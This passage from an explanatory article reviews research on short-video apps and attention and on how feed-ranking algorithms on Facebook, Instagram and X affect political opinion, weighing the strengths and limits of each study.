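On 10 July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) names the same four features and faults Meta's risk assessment and safeguards. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), which describes the legal basis as contestable, reports that the Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, build in real screen-time breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". Changing a default is milder than a ban, since users who like autoplay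 could turn it back on. The demand about the recommender is vaguer. A company could meet it by giving viewing time less weight, but the Commission would still need a way to judge whether the new ranking was better for users.

American courts have also begun to consider the design of these apps. In March 2026, in the first trial among thousands of social media addiction cases, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $6 million in damages. The European findings carry no penalty yet. The Commission began investigating Meta in May 2024, and PPC Land reports that the company can now present its defence before the Commission makes a final decision.

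## What heavy feed use does to concentration

Many people who spend hours a day on short videos say that their attention span has shrunk. Psychologists test several abilities separately and have no single measure of attention span. A feed could affect one of these abilities without affecting the others.

### What "attention span" can mean

Sustained attention is the ability to perform a task over time without lapses. The usual tests last several minutes and are deliberately dull. Inhibitory control is the ability to hold back an impulse. In the Stroop test, for example, people see the word "red" printed in blue and have to name the colour of the ink, so they must suppress the habit of reading the word. Prospective memory is remembering to do something later, such as taking a pill after lunch.

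Some researchers instead measure how long people stay on one thing before switching. Gloria Mark of the University of California, Irvine, found that office workers averaged about two and a half minutes on a screen before switching in 2004, and about 47 seconds in more recent studies. These figures measure how often people switch at their desks, and someone who switches every 47 seconds at work may still be able to concentrate through a two-hour exam.

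A person who has just closed TikTok may be distracted for a few minutes and then recover, or years of watching may have made it harder for them to concentrate at all. Most laboratory experiments on short video have tested for temporary effects, although people who worry about their attention span are usually worried about lasting ones.

### The correlation with short video

*Feeds, Feelings, and Focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025) combined 71 studies covering 98,299 people. Those who used short video more tended to do worse on measures of cognition and mental health. The table gives the correlations for cognition and their squares, which show how much of the variation in one measure goes with variation in the other. The last two rows come from a summary by the technology site Silicon Canals.

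| Short-video measure and outcome | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---:|---:|
| All measures of use, cognition overall | −0.34 | 12% |
| All measures of use, attention | −0.38 | 14% |
| All measures of use, inhibitory control | −0.41 | 17% |
| Time spent, cognition overall | −0.20 | 4% |
| Addiction-style scales, cognition overall | −0.37 | 14% |

For attention, the calculation is (−0.38)² ≈ 0.14. Differences in video use go with about 14% of the variation in attention scores, which leaves 86% for everything else. Another way to picture it is to split people at the median on both measures. If both follow bell curves, the share of heavier users with below-average attention would be

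1/2 + arcsin(0.38) / π ≈ 62%,

compared with 50% if the two had no relation. That is a fairly strong pattern by the standards of psychology, but 38% of the heavier users would still have better attention than the median.

Only 14 of the pooled studies measured cognition, so the evidence on attention comes from fewer than the 98,299 people in the full analysis. Most of those 14 studies asked people to rate their own attention and self-control instead of testing them. Nguyen and colleagues found weak links with memory and language and none with reasoning, though only one study measured reasoning. Results also varied widely between studies.

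The last two rows of the table matter most for anyone trying to cut down their screen time. Scores on addiction-style scales, which ask about loss of control and interference with daily life, were much more closely related to cognition than time spent was. A smaller survey of medical students, *Association of Short-Form Video Use With Attention Control and Sleep Quality*, found a broadly similar pattern. Students reported lower attention control if they opened short-video apps more often, but viewing time was not significantly related to attention control.

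The wording of the questionnaires may partly explain why poor concentration is linked more strongly to compulsive use than to long use. *From stress to screen*, a study of college students, measured addiction with a scale that includes the statement "I have difficulties focusing on my studies due to this short video app." *The association between short video addiction and perceived writing competence* measured attention partly by asking whether people struggled to concentrate on other tasks after using short-video apps. The two items are much the same, though one was used to measure addiction and the other attention. About half of the studies that Nguyen and colleagues collected used addiction-style scales, so this overlap may have inflated their correlations.

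On the other hand, the figure for time spent is probably too low. People are poor at estimating their own screen time, and random errors weaken a correlation. If only half of the variation in reported time reflected real differences, and the cognitive measures had no such errors, the true correlation would be

−0.20 / √0.5 ≈ −0.28.

Researchers rarely use phone logs, which would help measure feed use. Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the endless scroll?*, reviewed 42 studies of short video use among people aged 25 or under, none of which measured use objectively. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low for 12 studies and very low for the other 30.

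### Why heavy users might concentrate worse

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people who get used to fast, rewarding clips may find it harder to stick with slower tasks such as reading. That would produce a negative correlation, but so would the reverse, since people who already struggle to concentrate may prefer videos that need only 15 seconds of attention. A study of 563 Chinese students in Ebster and colleagues' review fits this second explanation. It found that inattention was associated with boredom, and boredom with problematic use of short video. That study also measured students at only one point in time, so it can't show which causes which either.

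A third factor could also produce the whole correlation. Suppose impulsive people watch more short videos and also concentrate less well. If impulsivity had a correlation of 0.62 with video use and −0.62 with attention, it would create a link between the two of

0.62 × (−0.62) ≈ −0.38,

even if watching had no effect on anyone. Those are high correlations for a single trait, so impulsivity alone is unlikely to explain everything. But poor sleep, stress and a chaotic home could each add something. In a study of Chinese primary pupils that Ebster and colleagues describe, parents' own heavy scrolling had a slightly stronger relation to children's attention problems (−0.092) than the children's viewing time did (−0.071). Parents who scroll a lot may be setting an example, or interrupting their children, or passing on a tendency to be distracted.

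The correlations aren't specific to short video either. Only about 10% of the studies Nguyen and colleagues reviewed controlled for other social media use. In the rest, someone who spends two hours on TikTok and another three on group chats and Instagram photos would count simply as a heavy TikTok user.

Nguyen and colleagues also mention a 2024 paper by Lin and colleagues that included both a survey and a longer-term experiment. In the survey, people who watched more short video had poorer sustained attention, but in the experiment, watching it did not significantly change attention. One experiment can easily miss a modest effect, but the result is a reason to be cautious about reading the surveys as cause and effect.

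### Ten minutes of TikTok

The clearest experimental effect so far is on prospective memory. In *Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions* (Chiossi, Haliburton and colleagues, 2023), 60 people judged whether strings of letters were German words. They also had to remember to press a special key whenever one of three colour words appeared, which happened 16 times in each half of the test. Between the halves they took a ten-minute break, during which each person either scrolled through their own TikTok or Twitter feed, watched a single YouTube video, or rested without a screen.

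After TikTok, accuracy on the 16 colour words fell from 80% to 49%. It stayed roughly the same in the other three groups. No group became significantly worse at recognising German words. People could still do the task in front of them after TikTok, but they often failed to do the extra thing they had planned to do.

The researchers also fitted a model of how people make quick decisions. In this model, evidence builds up over time with some random noise until it reaches a boundary for either the correct response or an error. If evidence builds at an average rate μ, the noise has size σ, and both boundaries are a distance B from the start, then

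P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2μB/σ²)).

Before TikTok, the fitted values were μ = 1.46, B = 1.94 and σ = 1.89, which give an accuracy of about 83%, close to the 80% observed. Afterwards μ was zero, which gives 50%. Chiossi and colleagues compare this to guessing, which may be misleading, because someone who forgot about the colour words would have classified them as ordinary words. The result looks more like people remembering the instruction about half the time.

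The drop was large, but the TikTok group had only 15 people. The assignment to groups wasn't fully random either. To ensure that people saw feeds tailored to them, the researchers randomly assigned each person either to rest or to use the app they already used most, so the TikTok group consisted of keen TikTok users. After the break, the resting and Twitter groups scored about 95% and 98%. Since those groups had barely changed, the TikTok group had probably started well below them. Comparing each group with its own earlier score partly corrects for this, but people who found the task harder to begin with may also have been easier to distract.

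TikTok disrupted participants' memory but Twitter and YouTube did not, which suggests that neither a personalised feed nor video is enough on its own. Chiossi and colleagues suspect the combination of video and rapid switching between topics. Participants didn't rate TikTok as significantly more engaging than the other activities, but the sample was too small for that comparison to be conclusive.

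Barton and Smyth (2025), in *Context-switching in short-form videos*, tested the switching more directly with 45 people. One group could switch between short videos as often as they liked, another could switch only a limited number of times, and a control group watched no short videos. Prospective memory got worse with unlimited switching and better with limited switching. There is no obvious reason why short videos should help memory, so the improvement might reflect practice at the task, or chance in a small sample. Still, both switching groups watched short videos, so the difference between them suggests that the pace of switching matters more than the length of each clip.

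*Swiping Disrupts Switching* describes a test of how well people switch between tasks. Seventy-two people first watched half an hour of TikTok-style videos, a documentary or nothing. The results suggest that those who watched the short videos made less use of advance cues to prepare for the next task, though the paper calls this evidence preliminary.

All these experiments tested people soon after they watched. The results are a good reason not to open TikTok halfway through a piece of work, but they don't show whether the effect lasts an hour or builds up over years.

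### Two weeks without mobile internet

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) ran a longer trial, reported in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, with 467 American and Canadian iPhone users who agreed to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online on a computer. About half, chosen at random, started at once. The rest started two weeks later and served as a control group until then.

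Participants took a five-minute test of sustained attention before the trial and after each fortnight. They had to press a key whenever they saw a city, which was 90% of the time, and do nothing when they saw a mountain. The score, called d-prime, rewards people for responding to cities and penalises them for responding to mountains:

d′ = z(share of cities pressed) − z(share of mountains pressed).

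Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who correctly presses for 98% of cities and mistakenly presses for 25% of mountains scores about 2.7. Reducing the mistakes to 20% would raise the score to about 2.9. The group that gave up mobile internet first improved by roughly that much, from an average of 2.75 to 2.91 over two weeks. The waiting group's average went from 2.85 to 2.81 over the same period, then rose to 3.00 after its own two weeks without mobile internet.

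Across both groups, the improvement was 0.23 standard deviations. Castelo and colleagues measured this against the spread of people's changes in score, so it isn't directly comparable with effects measured against the spread of the scores themselves. They say it is about as large as ten years of age-related decline, or a quarter of the gap between healthy adults and those with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The ageing comparison sounds dramatic partly because this ability changes slowly with age. In the first fortnight, 59% of people with the block improved, compared with 46% of those without it, so many people's scores in both groups simply shifted a little between tests.

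Of the 467 participants who agreed to the block, 266 set it up, and only 119 (25.5%) kept it on for at least ten of the 14 days. The main analysis included people who didn't comply, which avoids comparing the most disciplined participants with everyone else. Among those who complied, the improvement was only slightly larger, at 0.26 SD. Partial blocking may also help, which would explain the small difference, and the first group did cut its average phone use from 314 to 161 minutes a day.

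Dropout is a bigger weakness than low compliance. The main attention result comes from the 244 people who completed all three tests, about half of those who signed up. Dropout was similar in both groups, but people who finished the trial had better attention at the start than those who dropped out. Most participants wanted to use their phones less, so the result may not apply to people who are happy with their habits.

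Participants knew the purpose of the block, and some may have tried harder on the test because they expected to do better. Expectations can also affect self-ratings. During the first fortnight, the waiting group, which hadn't blocked anything yet, reported fewer lapses of attention (an average of 3.33 on a six-point scale, down from 3.55). Their phone use had fallen by only 14 minutes a day, and their test scores hadn't improved. People seem to report better concentration just from taking part in a study about it. That makes the objective test more convincing than the questionnaires, and it's another reason to be cautious about surveys in which people rate their own attention.

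The trial can't show which part of the mobile internet was responsible, because the block removed email, news, games and most notifications as well as TikTok. Participants slept a little more and spent more time outdoors and with other people, but none of the measured changes in time use, sleep, social connection or self-control explained the gain in attention. The researchers suggest that participants may have got more practice at focusing on one thing. It is also unclear whether the gain lasts. Two weeks after the first group got its internet back, its average had fallen to 2.85, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

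### Switching off the recommender

Testing whether the recommender itself affects concentration requires changing the recommendations while leaving people free to use the app. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), the abstract of a talk, describes an experiment of this kind on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. For four weeks, some participants turned off personalisation and others stopped using Douyin. Neither group's cognitive ability changed relative to the control group. However, the people without personalisation reported working or studying more efficiently, and they used Douyin less after the experiment.

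This is the most direct evidence on the recommender so far, and it points against a large effect on cognition. But the abstract gives no sample size or margin of error, so the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect like the one in the phone trial. The waiting group in that trial showed a similar gap between reported efficiency and tested ability. The benefit people reported may still be real, since someone who spends less time on Douyin may get more done without any change in their ability to concentrate.

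Gao (2022) registered what appears to be the same experiment, under the title *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage*, one day after its listed end date. Researchers normally register a trial before it starts. This commits them to particular outcomes, so they can't measure 20 things and report only the two that changed. Registering a trial after it ends offers much less protection against this.

A second Douyin experiment began in December 2024. *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)* (Gao, 2025) gives a planned sample of 750 people, split equally among normal use, use without personalisation and no use. Under the analysis plan, *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction* (Gao, Gao and colleagues), participants take the Stroop test and a reasoning test, and rate their own concentration each week. The experiment has no objective test of sustained attention, so it could miss the kind of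 change that Castelo and colleagues found. The registry has no results from the experiment. The researchers registered it ten days after the four-week treatment ended, while they were still monitoring participants' use.

Both Douyin experiments removed personalisation by having people log out and use the app as guests. Logging out also removes other things tied to an account, such as the creators someone follows. And if people watch less because the feed is duller, as they did on TipTop, any change in concentration could come from shorter viewing time.

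A Chinese trial by Gong and colleagues (2025), *The impact of algorithm and digital addiction on human capital accumulation*, is designed to deal with the second problem. The plan was to assign about 900 undergraduates at random to one of four groups for the four weeks before their final exams:

| | No time limit | Mandatory time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations on | Normal use | Time limit only |
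| Recommendations off | Algorithm off only | Both changes |

Comparing the two rows gives the effect of the recommender, averaged over students with and without a time limit, and comparing the columns gives the effect of the limit. If switching off recommendations helped only because students watched less, it should help less among those whose time was already limited. The limit won't make everyone's viewing time identical, but this trial comes closer than any other here to separating the effect of recommendations from the effect of viewing time.

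The outcomes include attention in class, grades, sleep and mental health. With 450 students on each side of a comparison, a standard calculation gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of

2.8 × √(1/450 + 1/450) ≈ 0.19 SD,

if nobody drops out. So the trial could detect an effect about as large as the one from blocking mobile internet, but could easily miss one half that size. Finding out whether the recommender matters less under a time limit is harder, because that takes a comparison between all four groups. Gong and colleagues registered the trial in October 2025, before it began, and planned to finish by the end of March 2026. They have posted no results on the registry.

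The next table lists what each experiment changed and what its result can therefore tell us about.

| Experiment | What changed | What the result is about |
|---|---|---|
| Chiossi and colleagues | Activity during a ten-minute break | Using TikTok as a whole |
| Barton and Smyth | Freedom to switch between short videos | Pace of switching |
| Castelo and colleagues | All internet access on the phone | Mobile internet as a whole |
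| The two Douyin experiments | Personalisation, or any use of Douyin | The recommender, including its effect on viewing time |
| Gong and colleagues | Recommendations and time limits | The recommender and viewing time separately |

Other researchers have switched off recommendations without testing attention. Gong, Li and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Recommendation on Time Preference*, asked people to turn them off on their short-video apps and measured their patience, or willingness to wait for a larger reward. Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025), in *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction*, ran a two-week experiment with 612 people in the EU to study mental health, problematic use and political polarization. The experiments that found clear changes in memory or attention all altered either the format or something broader than the recommender.

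### Children

Parents and schools worry most about children, whose self-control is still developing, but there is less experimental evidence on them than on adults. *Parental Information Intervention and Children's Short-Form Video Consumption* (Wu, 2025) describes the largest trial, which tested warnings to parents. It included 5,548 pupils aged about 9 to 11 at ten schools in a rural Chinese county. Between February and June 2024, parents received two text messages a month. In three groups the texts warned that short video was linked to poorer attention, and some texts added figures or mentioned school marks. The control group's texts reported only how much the child watched.

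Wu planned to measure whether parents set limits, how much their children watched, and how the children did in mathematics and on a Schulte grid, a timed test of finding numbers in order. The trial ended in June 2024, but Wu didn't register it until October 2025, and reported in the registration that 5,231 pupils had completed the follow-up. The registry lists no results. If Wu publishes any, readers won't be able to tell from the registration whether Wu chose these outcomes before anyone saw the data.

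Even a well-run version of this trial might find little. In Wu's initial survey, the median viewing time was 15 minutes a day, and each extra ten minutes was associated with attention scores only 0.4% lower. If that link were entirely causal and the texts cut viewing by five minutes a day, attention scores would rise by about 0.2%. A larger improvement might mean that parents had also started checking homework or enforcing bedtimes. The trial randomised the warnings but did not change the feeds, so it can't isolate the recommender's effect.

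Studies that follow children for years can at least show whether heavy use comes before attention problems, but few of them cover short video. Of the 42 studies in Ebster and colleagues' review, 88% were cross-sectional, and the longitudinal ones they describe tracked body image, depression or addiction scores, not attention.

Broader studies of digital media have found small links. In 2018 Chaelin Ra and colleagues reported on 2,587 Los Angeles teenagers who had no significant ADHD symptoms at the start. The study asked how many of 14 digital activities, ranging from texting to streaming music, they did many times a day. Over the next two years, symptoms appeared in 4.6% of those who did none that often and 9.5% of those who did seven. The study began before TikTok existed.

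A 2025 study by Samson Nivins, Torkel Klingberg and colleagues followed more than 8,000 American children for four years from about the age of ten. Children who spent more time on social media became slightly more inattentive over time, while television and video games showed no such link. Children who were inattentive at the start did not go on to use social media more. These results are better evidence than a single survey that social media use affects attention, rather than the reverse, and the contrast with television suggests that screen time in general isn't the cause. But the effect was small for each child, and something else that changed during those years, such as friendships or sleep, could have affected both social media use and attention. The study also measured social media use as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of the recommender from that of messages from friends.

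### Has everyone's attention declined?

Adults' scores on a standard test of concentration rose moderately between 1990 and 2021, according to a 2024 meta-analysis by Denise Andrzejewski and colleagues. They combined results from more than 20,000 people in 32 countries who took the d2 test, a timed search for particular targets in rows of similar letters. If feeds had badly damaged most people's concentration, these scores should have fallen.

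This counts against the popular claim that people in general can no longer concentrate. It is weaker evidence about short-video feeds, because TikTok reached the US only in 2018, near the end of the period. The test also takes only a few minutes and has a clear goal, so people could do well on it and still struggle to read a long book at home with a phone beside them. A rising average could also hide a decline among the heaviest users.

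Children's overall scores didn't improve in the same way. Recent generations of children worked faster than earlier ones but made more mistakes, which could mean they had become more impulsive. The meta-analysis can't show why, and any explanation based on short video would have to account for the many years of data from before short video became popular.

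## What happens to political opinion when the algorithm is switched off or on

Audits of political lean measure only what people see. To find out whether an algorithm affects opinion, researchers have to change real people's feeds in an experiment and then ask them about politics. The largest such experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the US presidential election of November 2020. They removed the ranking, the reshared posts or some of the posts from like-minded sources, and none of these changes had a detectable effect on political attitudes. A 2023 experiment on X also switched the algorithm on for people who had not been using it, and some of their opinions changed.

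Meta ran the 2020 experiments with outside academics. The academics who led the papers had the final say over the analysis and took no money from Meta, which had agreed not to block any results. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Wagner called the studies rigorous, but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that made the researchers less independent.

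### Chronological feeds and feeds without reshares

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds from 24 September to 23 December 2020, while a control group kept the normal ranking. The participants were US adults who had accepted an invitation at the top of their feeds. On Facebook, 14.6 million people saw the invitation, and 193,880 of them (1.3%) agreed to join the pool of participants. They were keen users. Those who kept the normal feed spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average US user who logs in at least monthly.

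People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. Some of that time went to other apps. Iyer reports about 2.2 extra hours on TikTok and 5.6 on YouTube over the whole study. People with chronological feeds also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, the share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil content fell by almost half.

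None of this had a significant effect on affective polarization, issue polarization (how far apart the two sides are on policy), political knowledge or whether people said they had voted. Iyer reports that the researchers suggested some explanations, including that three months may be too short and that participants' friends still had ranked feeds, so the algorithm could still influence what those friends read and passed on. Milli and colleagues point out that the trial also couldn't measure how an algorithm affects opinion by changing what people post.

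In a companion trial, mostly the same researchers removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds for three months. Reshares carried a lot of political news, so these users saw less of it, including less from untrustworthy sources. They also spent about 5% less time on Facebook than the control group. Again, the change had no significant effect on polarization, trust in the media or belief that the election was legitimate. The users without reshares knew less about the news, but when the researchers weighted the results to represent Facebook users in general, they could no longer distinguish this effect from zero.

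### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

The third trial addressed echo chambers. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) first measured how common one-sided feeds were among all adult US Facebook users. The median user got 50.4% of their posts from sources that shared their political leaning and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than 75% from like-minded sources. These figures classify posts by the friend, page or group they came from, so a cousin's holiday photos count as like-minded if Facebook's software predicts that the cousin shares the user's politics.

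The researchers then ran a trial with 23,377 users. For a random half, they demoted all content from like-minded sources for the same three months, as strongly as they could without leaving some people's feeds nearly empty. The table compares the make-up of the Facebook feed in the three trials.

| Source of posts | Normal ranking | Chronological | No reshares | Like-minded posts demoted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
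| Like-minded | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Opposing side | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| All others | 25.6% | 33.2% | 29.2% | 35.9% |

Demoting like-minded posts changed the political balance far more than the other two interventions did. The number of like-minded posts the average participant saw fell from 143 a day to 92. More of the replacement posts came from neutral sources than from opponents, because most people have few opponents among their friends and the pages they follow. Uncivil posts and posts from sources known for misinformation also became somewhat rarer.

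The trial measured eight attitudes that the team had specified in advance, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims about the election. Seven of the estimated effects were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth was a 0.056 SD increase in how closely people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology. None of the eight effects was statistically significant, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all of them. An effect of 0.12 SD would move the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th on a bell curve.

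People partly offset the change because they were more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw and less likely to react to each post from the other side.

A simpler explanation for the lack of effect is that Facebook users saw little political content. For the median US user, 6.9% of posts were political, and 55% of those came from like-minded sources. At these rates, someone who saw 267 posts a day would see about 18 political posts, ten of them from like-minded sources. Cutting like-minded posts by a third would remove three or four political posts a day from the feed of someone who also hears about the election from television, family and colleagues. That is a small change, although the estimate is rough because the participants saw more political content than most users.

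Nyhan and colleagues also note that they only reduced like-minded content, because increasing it could have done harm. Seeing more of it might polarize people even if seeing less doesn't depolarize them. Participants' attitudes may also have reflected years of earlier Facebook use. If so, people who had joined recently might have responded differently, but the researchers found no sign of this.

### Meta's emergency measures

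While the trials were running, Meta was changing the normal feed that served as their control. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that the company made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, some meant to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues hadn't reported these changes, so readers of their paper could conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation, when the protection might have come from the emergency measures.

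Bagchi and colleagues found in a separate set of Meta's data that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after election day and stayed lower until early March 2021. In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, so the emergency measures could account for a good part of the gap.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much. Set the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed at 1, which makes the share in the algorithmic feed 0.591. If the emergency measures had cut the algorithmic figure by 24% throughout the trial, the ordinary algorithm would have produced

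0.591 / (1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.78.

That is still 22% below the chronological feed. But only about 50 of the trial's 90 days came after the election. If the 24% cut applied only on those days, the average cut would be about 13%, and the ordinary algorithm would have been 32% below the chronological feed. Either way, the ranking would have reduced untrustworthy content, though by less than in the experiment. Both estimates assume that the measures did not affect the chronological feed. They also mix two definitions of untrustworthy content, since Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets while Guess and colleagues counted posts from any source with repeated reports against it.

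The dates of two of the measures also don't fit neatly with a drop that lasted from November to March. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes a leaked congressional memo, which Jackson helped to write, detailing 12 of the 63 measures. One reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the software's confidence that it was hate speech or incitement, so 60% confidence meant a 60% reduction. Meta withdrew this measure in early December and one aimed at voter-fraud claims on 30 November, then brought both back after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Other measures, or the news itself, probably contributed to the drop.

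Guess and colleagues stood by their process and results. They had warned in the original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results, and said their findings were more nuanced than Meta had made them sound. According to Courthouse News, Wagner told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much. Meta said it had been open about the changes.

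The criticism matters more for the findings on what people saw than for those on what they came to believe. Still, the chronological feed was compared with an unusually cautious algorithm, so the trial can't rule out that the ordinary algorithm affects opinion. The trial of like-minded sources is less affected, because both of its groups had ranked feeds with the emergency measures in place.

### Two experiments in one on X

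Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment between July and September 2023. X offered both kinds of feed, so the researchers could work without the company's help by paying people to use one or the other. They recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, and 4,965 people completed the final survey after an average of seven weeks.

At the start, 76% of participants used X's default algorithmic feed and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had used before. They could then compare people who switched feeds with people who stayed, both among the 1,206 who began on the chronological feed and among the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic one. This let them measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off, whereas the Meta trials had tested only switching it off.

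The table gives the results at the end of the seven weeks for all four groups.

| Outcome | Chronological throughout | Switched on | Algorithmic throughout | Switched off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of Republican issues among priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| No positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
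| Follow conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Follow political activists | 12.0% | 14.4% | 12.5% | 11.8% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's priorities 4.7 percentage points towards issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. This is equivalent to about one person in seven replacing one of their three priorities with a Republican one. People who switched the algorithm on were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change any of these opinions.

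The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 8.7 points for priorities and similarly wide intervals for the other two. Testing many opinions also makes it more likely that one will appear to move by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.21. Chance alone would produce a result that large about four times in a thousand. Switching the algorithm off moved the index 0.02 SD in the same direction.

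A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another don't by themselves show that the two groups differ. If switching the algorithm off undid the effect of switching it on, the two changes should add up to zero, but they add up to about 0.14 SD. The published intervals and probabilities imply a standard error of about 0.05 for that sum, which puts it nearly three standard errors from zero, so the asymmetry between switching on and switching off is probably real.

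Switching the algorithm on or off did not change affective polarization or which party people identified with. The changes in opinion seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. Democrats' opinions barely changed, although the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably.

### How far the feed's content explains the shift

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. The algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes per post as the chronological feed. It had 17 conservative posts in every 100, compared with 15 in the chronological feed, and 33 liberal posts, compared with 32. It also had more posts by political activists (27, compared with about 22) and fewer by news organisations (11, compared with 27).

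Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones about two to one in both feeds, which isn't surprising in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. Two or three extra conservative posts in a hundred is a small change to produce the shift in opinion. The results by party are also hard to explain by exposure alone. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts more for Democrats (from 5.4% to 9.3%) than for everyone else (from 52.4% to 54.2%), yet Democrats' views hardly changed while the other group's shifted.

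Gauthier and colleagues suggest that Republicans and independents were more open to being persuaded by conservative messages. The loss of news reports may also have mattered, since it was a much bigger change than the shift between left and right. People who switched the algorithm on also used X more, which could have contributed. The results remained when the researchers controlled for how much people used X afterwards, but the feed itself affected that use, so this check can't fully separate the effect of the feed from the effect of heavier use.

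Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, gives a similar interpretation in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). In his view, the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, which in the US in 2023 happened to be more conservative content, and the effect on opinion is a by-product. In another country or year, the same kind of algorithm could push opinion the other way.

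### Do people keep the accounts they find?

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Someone who starts following conservative activists while using the algorithmic feed still sees the activists' posts after switching the algorithm off, so the political content in that person's feed changes less than one might expect.

This explanation is based on fewer people than the opinion results. Only 2,387 participants let the researchers collect the list of accounts they followed, and 556 of those had begun on the chronological feed. In this group, people who switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists, by 0.18 SD (interval 0.05 to 0.32). They didn't follow more liberal accounts or more news outlets.

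A second piece of evidence comes from the 599 people who ran the browser extension at the end. It recorded their chronological feeds even if they weren't using them, which shows what they would have seen with the algorithm off. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of those who had switched the algorithm on, with an interval from 2.6 to 15.5. If the 599 had the same mix as the full sample, only about 140 of them had started on the chronological feed.

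Both results support the first part of the explanation, that the algorithm changes whom people follow. The rest has less support. The researchers collected the lists of followed accounts only once, after the trial, and no participant switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one and back. The evidence that people keep following the accounts is indirect. Those who switched the algorithm off after using it for longer followed much the same accounts as those who left it on.

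The results also give some reason to doubt that the algorithm steadily led people to conservative activists. If it had, long-term users of the algorithmic feed should have followed more of them than long-term users of the chronological feed did. The two groups followed activists about equally often (12.5% and 12.0%), and the algorithmic users followed conservative accounts only slightly more often (9.8% and 8.0%). However, researchers didn't assign people to these feeds before the trial, so other differences between the groups could be hiding an effect. For example, the chronological users were older and better educated, and used X more for news.

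The same comparison fits much better for opinions. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on held views close to those of long-term algorithmic users on all three measures, as one would expect if the algorithm's effect on opinion builds up within weeks and then lasts.

The change in opinion could last simply because people remember the arguments they read, rather than because of the accounts they follow. Someone convinced that the Trump investigations are unfair doesn't forget why when the posts stop. The trial randomised the feeds but not the accounts people followed, so it can't show whether following activists changed people's opinions or whether people sought out activists after changing their minds.

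Experiments in which people leave a platform entirely only partly test the algorithm's effect, because leaving also removes posts from friends and followed accounts, advertisements and hours of scrolling. In a 2018 experiment, leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. In 2020, another part of the Meta project had some of its 19,857 Facebook users deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the election. Their self-reported votes shifted away from Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Gauthier and colleagues see this as consistent with their explanation.

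The asymmetry may arise because people who had chosen the chronological feed react differently to an algorithm. Choosing that feed takes some effort, and it might appeal to those who want more control over what they see. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each starting group to match the other on age, education and other recorded traits, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that they couldn't match the groups on personality.

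### Slanted recommendations on an imitation of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and used it to run four experiments about gun control and the minimum wage, with a total of 8,883 people (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025).

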